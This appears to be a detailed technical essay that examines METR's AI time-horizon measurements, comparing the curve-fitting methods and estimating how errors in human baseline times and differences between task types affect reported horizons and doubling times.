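METR found that Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across all the reasonable methods, and its 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. The alternative methods mostly lowered recent models' 50% horizons, by up to 35%, and often raised their 80% horizons, by up to 100%.

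The alternative estimates generally fall inside Opus 4.6's wide bootstrap interval, but the interval cannot replace testing other curves, because every bootstrap round refits the same logistic curve and repeats any error caused by its shape. The alternatives also mostly lower the estimate, which suggests that the standard method systematically overstates the 50% horizons of the strongest models.

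### Which curve predicts best?

Several of these curves look plausible, so METR compared how well they predict results they were not fitted to. For each pair of a model and a task family, METR removed the model's attempts at that family, refitted the curve to the rest, and predicted the model's success rate on the missing tasks. It scored the predictions by squared error and by likelihood. Removing the whole family prevents the model's results on similar tasks from influencing the prediction.

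The logistic curve with a common slope had the lowest error on both measures. The Weibull curve, the local straight-line fit and most of the other logistic fits, including METR's standard one, came next, with errors about equal to one another. METR concluded that the noise added by estimating a separate slope for each model outweighs the benefit.

The result also helps explain what was wrong with the old penalty, which pulled each slope towards zero without good reason. METR had thought it might make sense to pull slopes towards their average instead. When it tried this, predictions on unseen tasks kept improving as the pull got stronger, and in the limit this pull gives every model the same slope.

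In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) confirmed the finding with a broader test. They divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. The common slope predicted better than METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures, which combined four scores with three ways of weighting the tasks. A shared curve that lets difficulty rise unevenly with human time did better still.

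Two of the four scores evaluate the horizon estimates directly. For a 50% horizon, a failure on a shorter task and a success on a longer one count equally against the estimate. For an 80% horizon, the failure counts four times as much as the success, because an agent should rarely fail tasks shorter than its 80% horizon. Separate slopes beat the common slope only on the 50% score with all tasks weighted equally. The case for the common slope is therefore strong for predicting success in general, but a little weaker for estimating the 50% horizon.

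Opus 4.6's two horizons under METR's common-slope fit imply a slope of about 0.84. Fitted separately, the slopes were about 1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.8 for Claude Mythos Preview and 0.6 for Opus 4.6, so Opus 4.6 looks like the outlier. If its true slope is closer to the common value, its 50% horizon was shorter than METR reported and its 80% horizon was longer.

A common slope also makes the 80% horizon redundant, because it would be about 19% of the 50% horizon for every model and the two would always rank models in the same order. Under that assumption, the 80% horizon stays below the suite ceiling only because it is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon.

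These tests cannot settle what happens at the top of the suite. They average over all the models, most of which are well below the ceiling, so they could miss a real difference in the slope of one strong model. They also use existing tasks, and two curves that predict those equally well can give different predictions for a 60-hour task.

### Is there a half-life for AI agents?

The logistic curve is convenient, but it does not come from a theory of why agents fail. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a simple theory, that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of human work that a task contains. Ord compares this to radioactive decay, in which an atom is equally likely to decay in the next minute however long it has already survived. The time in which half of a sample decays is its half-life.

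For an AI agent, the half-life is the 50% time horizon:

success = 0.5^(human time / horizon)

An agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord explains this by treating a long task as a chain of smaller ones, where failing any of them means failing the whole. By the same reasoning, an agent that can do a day's work half the time can do two days' work only a quarter of the time, because it has to succeed on both days.

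The theory has one parameter and the logistic curve has two, so the theory predicts that the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, that gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. The published figure was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He judged that his curve fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic one, better for some models and worse for others, and he thought it more plausible in advance because it is simpler. He compared the fits on charts and called for a formal test.

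The theory does much worse for Opus 4.6. It predicts an 80% horizon of about 3.9 hours, more than three times the 1 hour 10 minutes that METR's logistic curve gives. But failures on short tasks have flattened that curve. When METR removed those failures as an experiment, the curve gave a 50% horizon of 9 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over 2 hours, while the half-life theory would predict 2.9 hours. So most of the disagreement comes from Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes. Those failures are real, and the theory has trouble accounting for them, because a 12-hour half-life implies a 98.6% chance of success on a 15-minute task and a 99.9% chance on a one-minute task.

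In February 2026, Ord changed his mind. He explained in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that a new analysis of METR's data had convinced him that the failure rate is not constant. The analysis used the Weibull curve, which adds one parameter to the half-life theory:

success = 0.5^((human time / horizon)^k)

If k is 1, this is the half-life curve. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, and if k is above 1, it rises. Ord was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. The values of k clustered around 0.6 and changed little as models improved.

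With k at 0.6, an agent does better on long tasks than the half-life theory predicts, and worse on short ones. On a task four times its horizon, it succeeds 20% of the time instead of 6%. On a task a quarter of its horizon, it succeeds 74% of the time instead of 84%.

For people, k was about 0.37, so their success rate falls even more slowly on long tasks. Ord noticed something similar in his first paper. The human baseliners succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, which under a constant failure rate implies about 6% at 12 hours, but they actually succeeded more than 20% of the time. One possible reason is that people are better at recovering from their mistakes.

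But a mixture of easy and hard tasks would also produce a falling failure rate, even if the agent doesn't become more reliable as it works, as Ord pointed out in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on the hard half of the tasks and 24 hours on the easy half. Its 50% horizon over the whole set is about 3.4 hours. A single half-life of 3.4 hours would give it less than a 1% chance on a 24-hour task, but its average success rate on such tasks is 25%, nearly all of it from the easy half. The fitted curve would have a k below 1 even though the failure rate is constant on every task.

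Results from repeated attempts support the mixture explanation. If agents failed through random slips, an agent's attempts at the same task would often give mixed results, especially near its horizon. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that, under the common-slope curve, independent attempts should all pass or all fail for about 60% of model-task pairs. The actual figure was 83%. Whether an agent succeeds therefore depends much more on which task it gets than on luck during the attempt. This counts against the half-life theory's explanation of why agents fail, even where its curve fits the averages.

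The choice between the Weibull and logistic curves matters most at high reliability. According to Ord, the two fit METR's data about equally well, with the logistic slightly ahead, but the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic's. The gap shrinks to a factor of about two if the curves agree at both 50% and 80% and k is 0.6. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

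### Should an 80% horizon describe a typical task or an average over tasks?

The variation in difficulty among tasks of the same length also makes the 80% horizon ambiguous. It could be the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time on a task of typical difficulty, or the length at which its average success over all tasks of that length is 80%. The second length is shorter because a hard task lowers the average more than an easy task raises it.

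An agent with a one-hour 50% horizon and a slope of 1 succeeds on a typical 15-minute task 80% of the time. If another 15-minute task is as hard for the agent as a typical task 4.7 times as long, its success rate on that task is only 46%. On a third 15-minute task that is easier by the same factor, its success rate is 95%. Success is 34 points lower on the hard task but only 15 points higher on the easy one, so the average over the three tasks is about 74%. The tasks have to be shorter to bring the average back to 80%. At the 50% horizon, the average stays at 50% because the gains and losses are equal.

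The factor of 4.7 comes from *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis that estimates how hard each task is for AI models as well as how long it takes people. One standard deviation of difficulty is equivalent to making a task 4.7 times as long, and two are equivalent to making it about 22 times as long. The reanalysis puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at about 21 minutes for a typical task but only 0.8 minutes for the average over tasks, compared with METR's figure of 15 minutes. The reanalysis argued that METR was effectively reporting the horizon for a typical task, and so overstated what models can do at 80% reliability by roughly a factor of ten.

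A METR researcher replied that the method comes closer to describing the average. METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task of about a given length, including the unusually hard and easy ones. It never calculates the typical difficulty of tasks of that length, so it cannot report a horizon for the typical task. A statistician who works with METR added that the curve already reflects the variation in difficulty through its shallower slope. The researcher who did the reanalysis accepted that METR's method does not describe a typical task, but was not convinced that it describes the average either.

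METR's side has the stronger argument. A curve fitted to pooled results estimates the average success rate at each task length, though it is accurate only if that average follows a logistic curve. Nguyen and Fithian define the time horizon the same way, as the human time at which the average success rate over tasks of that length equals the chosen percentage. Their most detailed statistical model gives each task its own difficulty, and they average over those difficulties before calculating a horizon. The average is also more useful to someone choosing what to delegate, who usually does not know in advance whether a task will be unusually hard for an AI.

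Estimates can differ widely even when they use the same definition of the horizon. For the strongest model in the reanalysis, which the METR researcher took to be Claude Opus 4.5, the average-task 80% horizon was about 5 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 42 minutes. The METR statistician had built a separate statistical model with the same definition and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. The two average-task estimates therefore differ by more than a factor of ten.

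Part of the gap probably comes from how the two analyses treat tasks that nobody timed. The reanalysis counts errors in the estimated human times as differences in difficulty, which makes tasks of the same length look more varied and lowers the average-task horizon. The METR statistician separated estimated times from measured ones and used only the measured times to define the horizon.

This does not fully explain the 5-minute figure, which puzzled the METR researcher too. In the example above, a one-standard-deviation factor of 4.7 would shorten the 80% horizon from 15 minutes to about 8.5, not to 1 or 2. The reanalysis also gives each task its own slope, which may account for some of the rest, because tasks with very shallow slopes remain uncertain however short they are. The author found 5 or 6 minutes surprisingly short given their experience with the models, but was willing to believe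 it because it is hard to get a task exactly right on the first attempt.

How the 80% horizon is defined affects its level much more than its growth rate. In the reanalysis, both versions double every 4.3 months, close to METR's own estimate. If growth stays exponential, the typical-task horizon reaches one month of human work in February 2029 and the average-task horizon in October 2030.

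## How well are the human times known?

METR fits its curves as if it knew exactly how long each task takes people, but it knows most lengths only roughly. More than a third of single timed attempts differ from the task's true length by more than a factor of two, and METR had to estimate the lengths of most of its longest tasks. These errors barely change the doubling time measured over many years. They have a much larger effect on the estimated horizons of the strongest models and on estimates of how fast horizons have grown since early 2025.

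### How a task gets its length

METR found most of its baseliners through its employees' professional contacts. *Against the METR graph*, by Nathan Witkin, describes the payment terms given in METR's paper on HCAST, for which 140 people made 563 attempts. METR paid them $50 to $100 an hour. Anyone who succeeded at a task got a bonus of half their hourly rate times the average time all baseliners spent on it, and the fastest got a second bonus of their full hourly rate times that average. On a task averaging four hours, someone paid $75 an hour could earn an extra $150 for succeeding and another $300 for being fastest.

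METR records the baseliners' screens and audio, reviews the recordings for cheating, and throws out attempts with problems such as the use of banned AI tools. Kwa and colleagues ended up with 286 successful attempts out of about 460 on the HCAST tasks in the original suite. Of those tasks, 21 had no successful attempt, and the others averaged just under four successes each.

People's times on a given task are roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. METR averages them with a geometric mean, which Kwa and colleagues found predicts agents' success better than an ordinary mean. According to METR's January 2026 note on limitations, an ordinary mean would have made the average times about 25% longer.

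Kwa and colleagues left out failed attempts for two reasons. To use them properly, METR would have had to estimate how the chance of success on each task rises with working time, and collecting enough attempts for that was impractical. Many failures also had causes that do not apply to an AI agent. Some baseliners lacked the expertise for a task, and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom or an interruption. The pay encouraged giving up, since a baseliner could often expect to earn more by making a quick guess and moving on.

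Leaving out failures makes the recorded times too short. Suppose two people finish a task in 2 and 3 hours and a third gives up after 6. METR records the geometric mean of the two successful times, about 2.4 hours. If the third person was working seriously, the task would have taken them more than 6 hours, so the geometric mean for all three is more than 3.3 hours. The bias is largest on long tasks, where the baseliners' success rate is often below 50%. Kwa and colleagues are less confident in the recorded lengths of these tasks and expect they may be underestimates.

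When nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, a METR researcher estimates its length, sometimes with an expert's help. METR had a person complete each task in the original suite at least once to check that it was possible. Many of these people were METR staff or worked under looser conditions, so their times do not count as baselines, but researchers use them, along with times for similar tasks, to make the estimates. METR timed people on only five of TH1.1's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, probably in part because it paid baseliners for at most eight hours per task. It also had to estimate the lengths of the much longer tasks it added in November 2026.

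### How large are the errors?

In a March 2026 analysis for METR, Barry measured the errors in both timed and estimated task lengths. For timed tasks, Barry compared different people's successful times on the same task. For estimates, Barry compared what a researcher had written down before anyone succeeded at the task with the later times. About 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of 4. For a task whose true length is two hours, a single attempt would typically take between 40 minutes and 6 hours, and an estimate would typically fall between 30 minutes and 8 hours.

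On a logarithmic scale, errors in task length have a standard deviation of 0.78 when the length comes from a single attempt and 1.05 when it comes from an estimate. Averaging several attempts divides the error by the square root of their number, so with four successful attempts the standard deviation is 0.39, and 80% of lengths fall within a factor of about 1.6 of the true value.

The figure for estimates may be optimistic. Barry could check estimates only on tasks that somebody later completed, but METR still uses them mostly for tasks that no baseliner has finished. People are probably worse at guessing how long those take.

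Random errors of this size make the longest time estimates in the suite too high on average. A task rated at 24 hours could be a 10-hour task that METR overestimated or a 58-hour task that it underestimated by the same factor. If 10-hour tasks are more common than 58-hour tasks, the first explanation is more likely.

The size of the effect depends on how true lengths are distributed. Suppose they centre on 30 minutes with a standard deviation of 2 on the logarithmic scale, which puts 95% of tasks between about half a minute and 25 hours, close to HCAST's range. The best guess at a task's true length is then

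ln(true length / 30 min) = 2² / (2² + error²) × ln(rating / 30 min)

where *rating* is the recorded length and *error* is the standard deviation of the rating's error. A 24-hour rating is 48 times the centre, and ln 48 is 3.87. For an estimate, the fraction is 4 / (4 + 1.05²), or 0.784, which reduces 3.87 to 3.03. Converting back from logarithms gives 21 times 30 minutes, or about 10 hours.

| Basis of a 24-hour rating | Error | Best guess at true length |
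|---|---|---|
| Researcher's estimate | 1.05 | about 10 h |
| One successful attempt | 0.78 | about 14 h |
| Four successful attempts | 0.39 | about 21 h |

The estimated task has only about an 18% chance of really taking 24 hours or more. This example depends on the assumed distribution of true task lengths, and METR's staff may have set out to write long tasks. If true lengths centred on 8 hours with a standard deviation of 1, the same estimate would shrink to between 13 and 14 hours.

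Random errors in task lengths cause a bias in the opposite direction from the one caused by leaving out failed attempts. The random errors probably matter more on the longest tasks, because most of those tasks' lengths are estimates. Leaving out failures still affects these estimates indirectly, because researchers base them partly on the times of successful attempts at similar tasks.

### What do the errors do to the strongest models' horizons?

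If METR rates 10-hour tasks at 24 hours, the error hardly affects the horizon of a weak model, which fails them either way. But a model that solves half of them gets a horizon near 24 hours when it should get one near 10. Errors in task lengths therefore tend to raise the 50% horizons of models close to the suite ceiling.

Underestimated human times lower 80% horizons for nearly every model. If METR rates a two-hour task at 20 minutes, a model's failures on it look like failures on an easy task, which the logistic fit penalises heavily. Overestimates have less effect, because a success on a task that looks slightly too hard is not very surprising.

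The simpler of Barry's two corrections lowers every task length above 8 hours to 8. This reduced recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%, which would take Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to between 10 and 11. Older models' horizons and the 80% horizons changed less. A few models still had horizons above 8 hours, which Barry found somewhat reassuring because it suggests that gross overestimates of the longest tasks do not explain their results. However, the cap would not correct a two-hour task rated at six hours, and once no task is longer than 8 hours, any horizon above 8 depends entirely on extending the fitted curve beyond the task lengths.

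The other correction is called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Barry could not remove the errors from the lengths but could add more and watch the effect:

1. Multiply each task's length by a random factor, drawn with the error that suits a timed or an estimated task, and leave the SWAA tasks alone.
2. Refit the curve, and repeat with 200 sets of random factors at each of several noise levels.
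3. Fit a trend to the way the horizon changes as the noise grows.
4. Extend the trend backwards to the point where the lengths would contain no error.

With METR's usual curve, adding as much noise again as the data already contain multiplies Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by about 1.57 on average. Removing the existing noise should then divide the horizon by the same factor, reducing it from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes.

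| Curve | 50% horizon, uncorrected | Corrected | Corrected, private tasks only | 80% horizon, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (METR's method) | 12 h | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Logistic with reliability ceiling | about 11 h | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min | 1 h 25 min |
| Weibull | about 11 h | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min | 1 h 14 min |
| Logistic, common slope | about 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min | 1 h 30 min |

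The corrected estimates agree with one another much better than the uncorrected ones do. The correction is only 6% with a common slope, compared with 36% for METR's method, probably because errors in the task lengths distort the estimates in large part by flattening each model's individual curve. So some of the disagreement between curves in the previous section may come from errors in the human times.

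Barry treats these numbers with caution because the method extends a trend into a region with no data and requires knowing the size and form of the errors in advance. In individual simulations, adding the same amount of noise again raised Opus 4.6's horizon by anywhere from 0% to 150%. Barry estimates that the correction would lower the model's 50% horizon by 25% to 40% on average, but that any reduction from 0% to 60% is possible. For models before Claude Opus 4.5, the correction made little difference to the 50% horizon.

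### Does the doubling time survive?

An error that multiplies all human times by the same factor multiplies every horizon by that factor too, so it cannot change the doubling time. Independent errors also matter little, because they partly cancel across tasks. When Kwa and colleagues multiplied each task's length by a random factor drawn from the spread of baseline times, their forecast hardly changed.

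On 29 November, ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, published a fuller test, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. Unlike METR, ErnestScribbler let the human times vary, allowing for the small number of timings, the failed attempts and the tasks that nobody completed. AI tools wrote almost all the code.

| Change to the analysis | Effect |
|---|---|
| Include uncertainty in the human times | Horizon intervals 14% wider |
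| Shift all human times by the typical spread between people | Horizons 2.3 times higher or lower |
| Count failed human attempts | Horizons 28% to 47% higher |
| All variations | Doubling time moves by less than 10% |

The factor of 2.3 is close to the 2.2 that Barry's figures imply (a log error of 0.78). It applies if METR's baseliners as a group are faster or slower than some other group by as much as individual baseliners typically differ from each other. The 14% increase in interval width looks small beside it because the intervals were already wide. The squares of independent errors add, so a 14% increase means that the uncertainty in the human times is a little over half as large as the uncertainty from the choice of tasks and attempts.

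Counting failures raises horizons, while Barry's correction for noise lowers them. Applying both to Opus 4.6 would take its horizon from 12 hours down to 7 hours 38 minutes and then back up to 10 or 11 hours. This estimate is very crude, because nobody designed the two corrections to work together. Counting every failure may also be wrong, since a baseliner who gave up after ten minutes to try a better-paid task tells us little about how long the task takes.

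Errors in the human times that grow or shrink with task length can distort the doubling time. METR argues in its limitations note that the effect would be small, because the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length. Horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which is 14.4 doublings. If METR's task lengths were accurate for short tasks but three times too long at 12 hours, there would have been 12.8 doublings, and the doubling time would be about 12% longer.

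The same error distorts the trend far more over a shorter period. By METR's figures, the time horizon doubled 3.6 times between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about one hour, and Opus 4.6, about a year later. If the estimated lengths of the longest tasks were three times too long, Opus 4.6's horizon would be 4 hours, which is only two doublings, and the doubling time for that year would be almost 80% longer. Tom Cunningham, also at METR, told the note's author that because most long tasks have no baselines, a systematic mistake about their lengths could mislead METR about how much progress accelerated in 2025.

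ErnestScribbler identified a bias of this kind but could not test it. The baseliners timed on the harder tasks may have been stronger than those timed on the easier ones. Suppose the stronger baseliners work twice as fast. A task that takes them 4 hours would take the others 8, but METR records 4. If ordinary baseliners were timed on the 15-minute tasks, a rise in horizon from 15 minutes to 4 hours on METR's scale would be a rise to 8 hours in ordinary baseliners' time. That is five doublings instead of four over the same period, so the true doubling time would be 20% shorter.

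Even if METR does not assign its best people to the hardest tasks, leaving out failures has a similar effect, because the baseliners who succeed on a hard task are likely to be the strongest ones. A proper test would compare the same people across tasks of different lengths, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* also lacked some of the raw data, so it treated human times as known, and it warns that its intervals are too narrow as a result.

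### Are the baseliners the wrong people?

Witkin thinks the human times are bad enough to make METR's chart worthless, and considers them a more serious problem than the artificiality of the tasks. By his count, METR timed about three people on each task, and it drew them from its own social circle. He argues that this sample cannot support claims about how long tasks take "humans". Confidence intervals would not solve the problem, in his view, because the people are not a random sample and many of them did several tasks.

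METR did not comment before the newsletter Transformer published his essay, so its answers have to come from what its researchers had written elsewhere. Kwa cited cost to explain the number of people. In a reply to abstractapplic's *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (2025), he said that METR made the fewest tasks it could while still getting acceptable error bars, and had already spent more than $150,000. The January 2026 note defends the small number of timings on the grounds that random errors had little effect on the trend.

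That defence works against the complaint about sample size but not the complaint that the baseliners came from METR's circle, because a bias they all share does not average out. The direction of the bias is less clear. Most of the baseliners attended one of the world's top 100 universities, so they may well be faster than typical engineers, but the note adds that top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would be faster still.

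Witkin's other main criticism is that baseliners were paid by the hour, so they earned more by taking longer. The speed bonus was meant to prevent this, but only the fastest baseliner received it, and Witkin argues that the average one still gained by going slowly. A simple calculation partly supports him. Suppose three equally able people earn $75 an hour and their times vary as widely as Barry found. One who stretches a four-hour task to five hours earns another $75, but is about 8 percentage points less likely to win the $300 speed bonus, which costs that person about $24 on average.

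But this assumes that the baseliner has nothing else to do. An hour on another METR task would also pay $75, plus a chance at a new bonus, so working slowly makes sense only when no other work is available. Kwa and colleagues worried instead that baseliners would rush or give up in order to move on. Both could have happened, and METR has not published an experiment with a different pay scheme that would settle the question.

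Witkin's strongest evidence comes from METR's own appendix. Kwa and colleagues gave five real problems from one of METR's software repositories to the people who maintained it and to outside baseliners. The baseliners took 5 to 18 times longer. One problem, an error about a missing file, took a maintainer 5 minutes and a baseliner 81. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a baseliner 113, and the baseliner's solution still needed changes before METR could use it. Witkin concludes from this that the human times, and so the horizons, are almost certainly inflated.

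Whether the human times are inflated depends on whose time the horizon should measure. METR intends the time of a skilled person who is new to the project. On these problems, Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse than the maintainers' times would predict, but about as well as the baseliners' times would predict. Agents also start without knowing the project, so the baseliners' times are better for predicting whether agents will succeed. Someone deciding whether to replace an experienced maintainer needs to compare agents with maintainers, and for that purpose Witkin is right that a five-hour horizon could mean much less than five hours of work saved.

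METR also watched recordings of 50 baselines. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across the baselines, they spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to forward a network port. Witkin takes both findings as further proof that the times are too long.

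He does not think the errors cancel out in the trend. He argues that specialists would finish the long tasks much faster, while very short tasks have a natural minimum time, so better baselines would compress the scale and lengthen the doubling time. This is plausible, but some of his own evidence points to the opposite bias, which ErnestScribbler also suspects. Time spent on instructions is a larger share of a short task than of a long one, so removing it would shorten the short tasks most, stretch the scale and make progress look faster.

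In the comments under the essay, one Transformer reader objected that the chart must contain some signal, and another said it was interesting for its exponential pattern, not its exact minutes. Witkin replied that the chart should not change anyone's views at all, since the noise hides everything except that AI is getting better at software engineering, which nobody doubts. This goes too far, because errors of a factor of two, three or even ten are small against a rise of more than 20,000 times, and could produce that rise only if they grew enormously with task length. His doubts are much better justified for the past year or two, where a threefold error can nearly double the doubling time.

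### Should people's own success rate be the standard?

METR has used people mainly to time tasks, but their failure rates could also set a standard for models. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than METR's human baseliners, instead of the task length at which it succeeds half the time. It argues that people also succeed less than half the time on long tasks. The curve fitted to the baseliners gives them a 22% chance of success on a 16-hour task and about 3% on a one-month task, so a 50% standard requires models to be more reliable than people on tasks that long.

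The new horizon is the length at which the model's curve and the human curve cross. Both are logistic curves, so

ln crossing = (model slope × ln model horizon − human slope × ln human horizon) / (model slope − human slope)

where each horizon is the 50% horizon. The baseliners' horizon is about 1.5 hours, and a 22% chance at 16 hours implies a slope of about 0.535. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours in this analysis and crossed the human curve at 4.5 hours, which implies a slope of about 0.88. On shorter tasks GPT-5 was more reliable than the baseliners, and on longer ones they were.

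As the model's slope approaches the human slope, the denominator approaches zero and the crossing point goes to infinity. In the table, the model's 50% horizon stays at 2.3 hours and only its slope changes.

| Model slope | Crossing point |
|---|---|
| 0.88 | 4.5 hours |
| 0.70 | 9 hours |
| 0.60 | about 76 hours |
| 0.55 | millions of hours |

Two almost parallel curves meet very far away, if they meet at all. The measure doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period, because the models' horizons were rising while their slopes were approaching the human slope.

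*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* applies the measure to METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, whose slope had nearly reached the human one. The resulting horizon is more than 800,000 years of continuous work, a figure that the researcher who proposed the measure did not take literally. If well-paid people did about twice as well as METR's baseliners on the longest tasks, the same model's horizon would be only 35.9 minutes.

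An infinite horizon is possible in principle, because a model could be more reliable than people at every task length. But the estimate depends on how steeply human success falls with length, which is the part of the human data METR trusts least. Many baseliners failed because they guessed or gave up. METR considers the human horizon of 1.5 hours artificially low. It had expected around 8 hours, since it paid people for up to 8 hours per task.

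Some mistakes also raise a model's estimated time horizon. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten its fitted curve, as they did for Opus 4.6, and a flatter curve moves the crossing point to a longer task length even if the model has not improved on long tasks. Errors in the human times flatten the curves too.

The researcher agreed that the result shows the need for better human baselines, but argued that the forecast is less sensitive to them than the horizon estimate is. Assuming the stronger human performance delays the date when models match people at every task length only from early to late 2026. That forecast extrapolates the human curve well beyond the tasks that anyone has timed.

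## Does human time predict AI success equally well at every length and in every field?

Even if METR knows exactly how long every task takes people, a time horizon is a useful summary only if longer tasks are also harder for AI models. In software they mostly are, but in some other fields human time hardly predicts success at all, and a model that passes half of the two-hour tasks may also pass about half of the two-day ones.

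METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 3 minutes to 30 covers the same distance as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and readers naturally take the two as equal progress. They are equal only if a tenfold increase in human time adds the same difficulty for AI at both lengths. Nguyen and Fithian use "predictiveness" for how well human time predicts success, and "comparability" for whether multiplying human time by the same factor adds the same difficulty everywhere. They examined both on the 228 tasks of TH1.1, using METR's results for 26 models.

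### Inferring difficulty from the models' results

METR fits a logistic curve that uses the logarithm of a task's human time as the task's difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimate difficulty from the models' successes and failures. If nearly every model passes one ten-minute task and only the strongest models pass another, the two tasks take humans the same time but differ greatly in difficulty for AI.

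Their more detailed model describes each attempt with the formula

log-odds of success = ability − slope × difficulty

where *ability* belongs to the AI model, *difficulty* belongs to the task, and all models share one *slope*. Human time enters only through the difficulty. The fit works as follows:

1. Write each task's difficulty as the sum of three parts: a value that depends on its human time, an offset that it shares with its task family, and an offset of its own.
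2. For the part that depends on human time, use a spline that can rise or stay level as tasks get longer but never fall.
3. Estimate the difficulties from all the models' results, refit the spline to those difficulties, and repeat until the estimates settle.
4. For any given human time, average a model's chance of success over the whole spread of difficulties that tasks of that length can have. The 50% horizon is the length at which this average is 50%.

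The family offsets replace METR's rule of down-weighting large task families. Repeated runs of the same task usually all pass or all fail, so the model also includes a correlation between runs. Six passes on one task therefore count for less than six passes on six different tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian also fitted a simpler version that puts the same kind of spline into METR's common-slope curve and has no task-specific offsets.

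### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

The fitted spline converts human time into AI difficulty. Over most of the suite's range, it is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of human time adds about the same difficulty. But it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take people half an hour are barely harder for models than tasks that take two minutes.

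The next table uses invented numbers to show how horizons change when AI success falls more slowly with human time at some task lengths than at others. Suppose a tenfold increase in human time normally divides the odds of success by 7, about what METR's common slope implies, but by only 1.5 between 3 and 30 minutes.

| Model's 50% horizon | Success on 3-minute tasks | Success on 30-minute tasks | Success on 5-hour tasks |
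|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 50% | 40% | 9% |
| 30 minutes | 60% | 50% | 13% |
| 5 hours | 91% | 88% | 50% |

The first two models are almost equally good, although one has ten times the horizon of the other. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is also a tenfold increase, but it takes a far larger improvement.

Nguyen and Fithian show the same thing by plotting each model's fitted success rate at seven task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, against the model's release date. The lines for 4-minute and 15-minute tasks are close together, while the others are well apart. At every task length, a model with a 15-minute horizon beats one with a 4-minute horizon by less than other jumps on the chart would suggest.

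The cause of the flat stretch is unclear. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, METR's baseliners often spent much of their time reading instructions, so human time may partly measure overhead that has little to do with how hard the task is for a model. The suite also changes from SWAA to HCAST tasks near the start of this range.

Predictiveness and comparability therefore both fail over the same range of task lengths. Nguyen and Fithian compare the spline with a line on which human time would explain half of the variation in difficulty. METR's tasks do well by this standard overall, but those that take humans 2 to 30 minutes do badly.

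The test on unseen tasks supports the spline. Both versions of the new model predicted better on average than the common-slope fit on all 12 measures described earlier. Most of the gain came from six AI models from roughly the GPT-4 period, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their new horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For most individual AI models, the advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. All three curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the flat stretch is little help in judging how far to trust a horizon of several hours.

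### Ability without minutes

The ability numbers in the formula measure what a model can do without converting it into human time. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled these numbers with two constants and compared them with METR's published horizons on a logarithmic scale. The R² (the share of variation in one set of numbers that the other explains) was 0.996. The horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's own model matched METR's visibly less well.

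METR's curve was meant to estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The straight-line fit uses a model's results on every task, and the flat stretch covers a small part of the range, so the fit cuts through that stretch and places each model roughly according to its overall ability. For a GPT-4-era model, the estimate in minutes is therefore somewhat wrong, but the model's position relative to the others is about right.

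So METR's chart is more reliable as a record of ability on METR's own tasks than as a set of durations, at least for models with horizons of a few minutes. The ability estimates still depend partly on human time, because the statistical model uses it to help estimate each task's difficulty. They also come from the same 228 tasks, so any way in which those tasks are unrepresentative affects the estimates too.

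### How far do horizons differ between fields?

METR applied its method to other fields and found similar exponential trends at very different levels. According to METR's January 2026 note, horizons in mathematics are fairly close to those in software, but horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter, for reasons such as poor perception. An agent with a two-hour horizon in software would therefore have a horizon of one to three minutes in visual computer use. If both horizons doubled every four months, computer use would lag by about two years. The note also estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. On its page of current figures, METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

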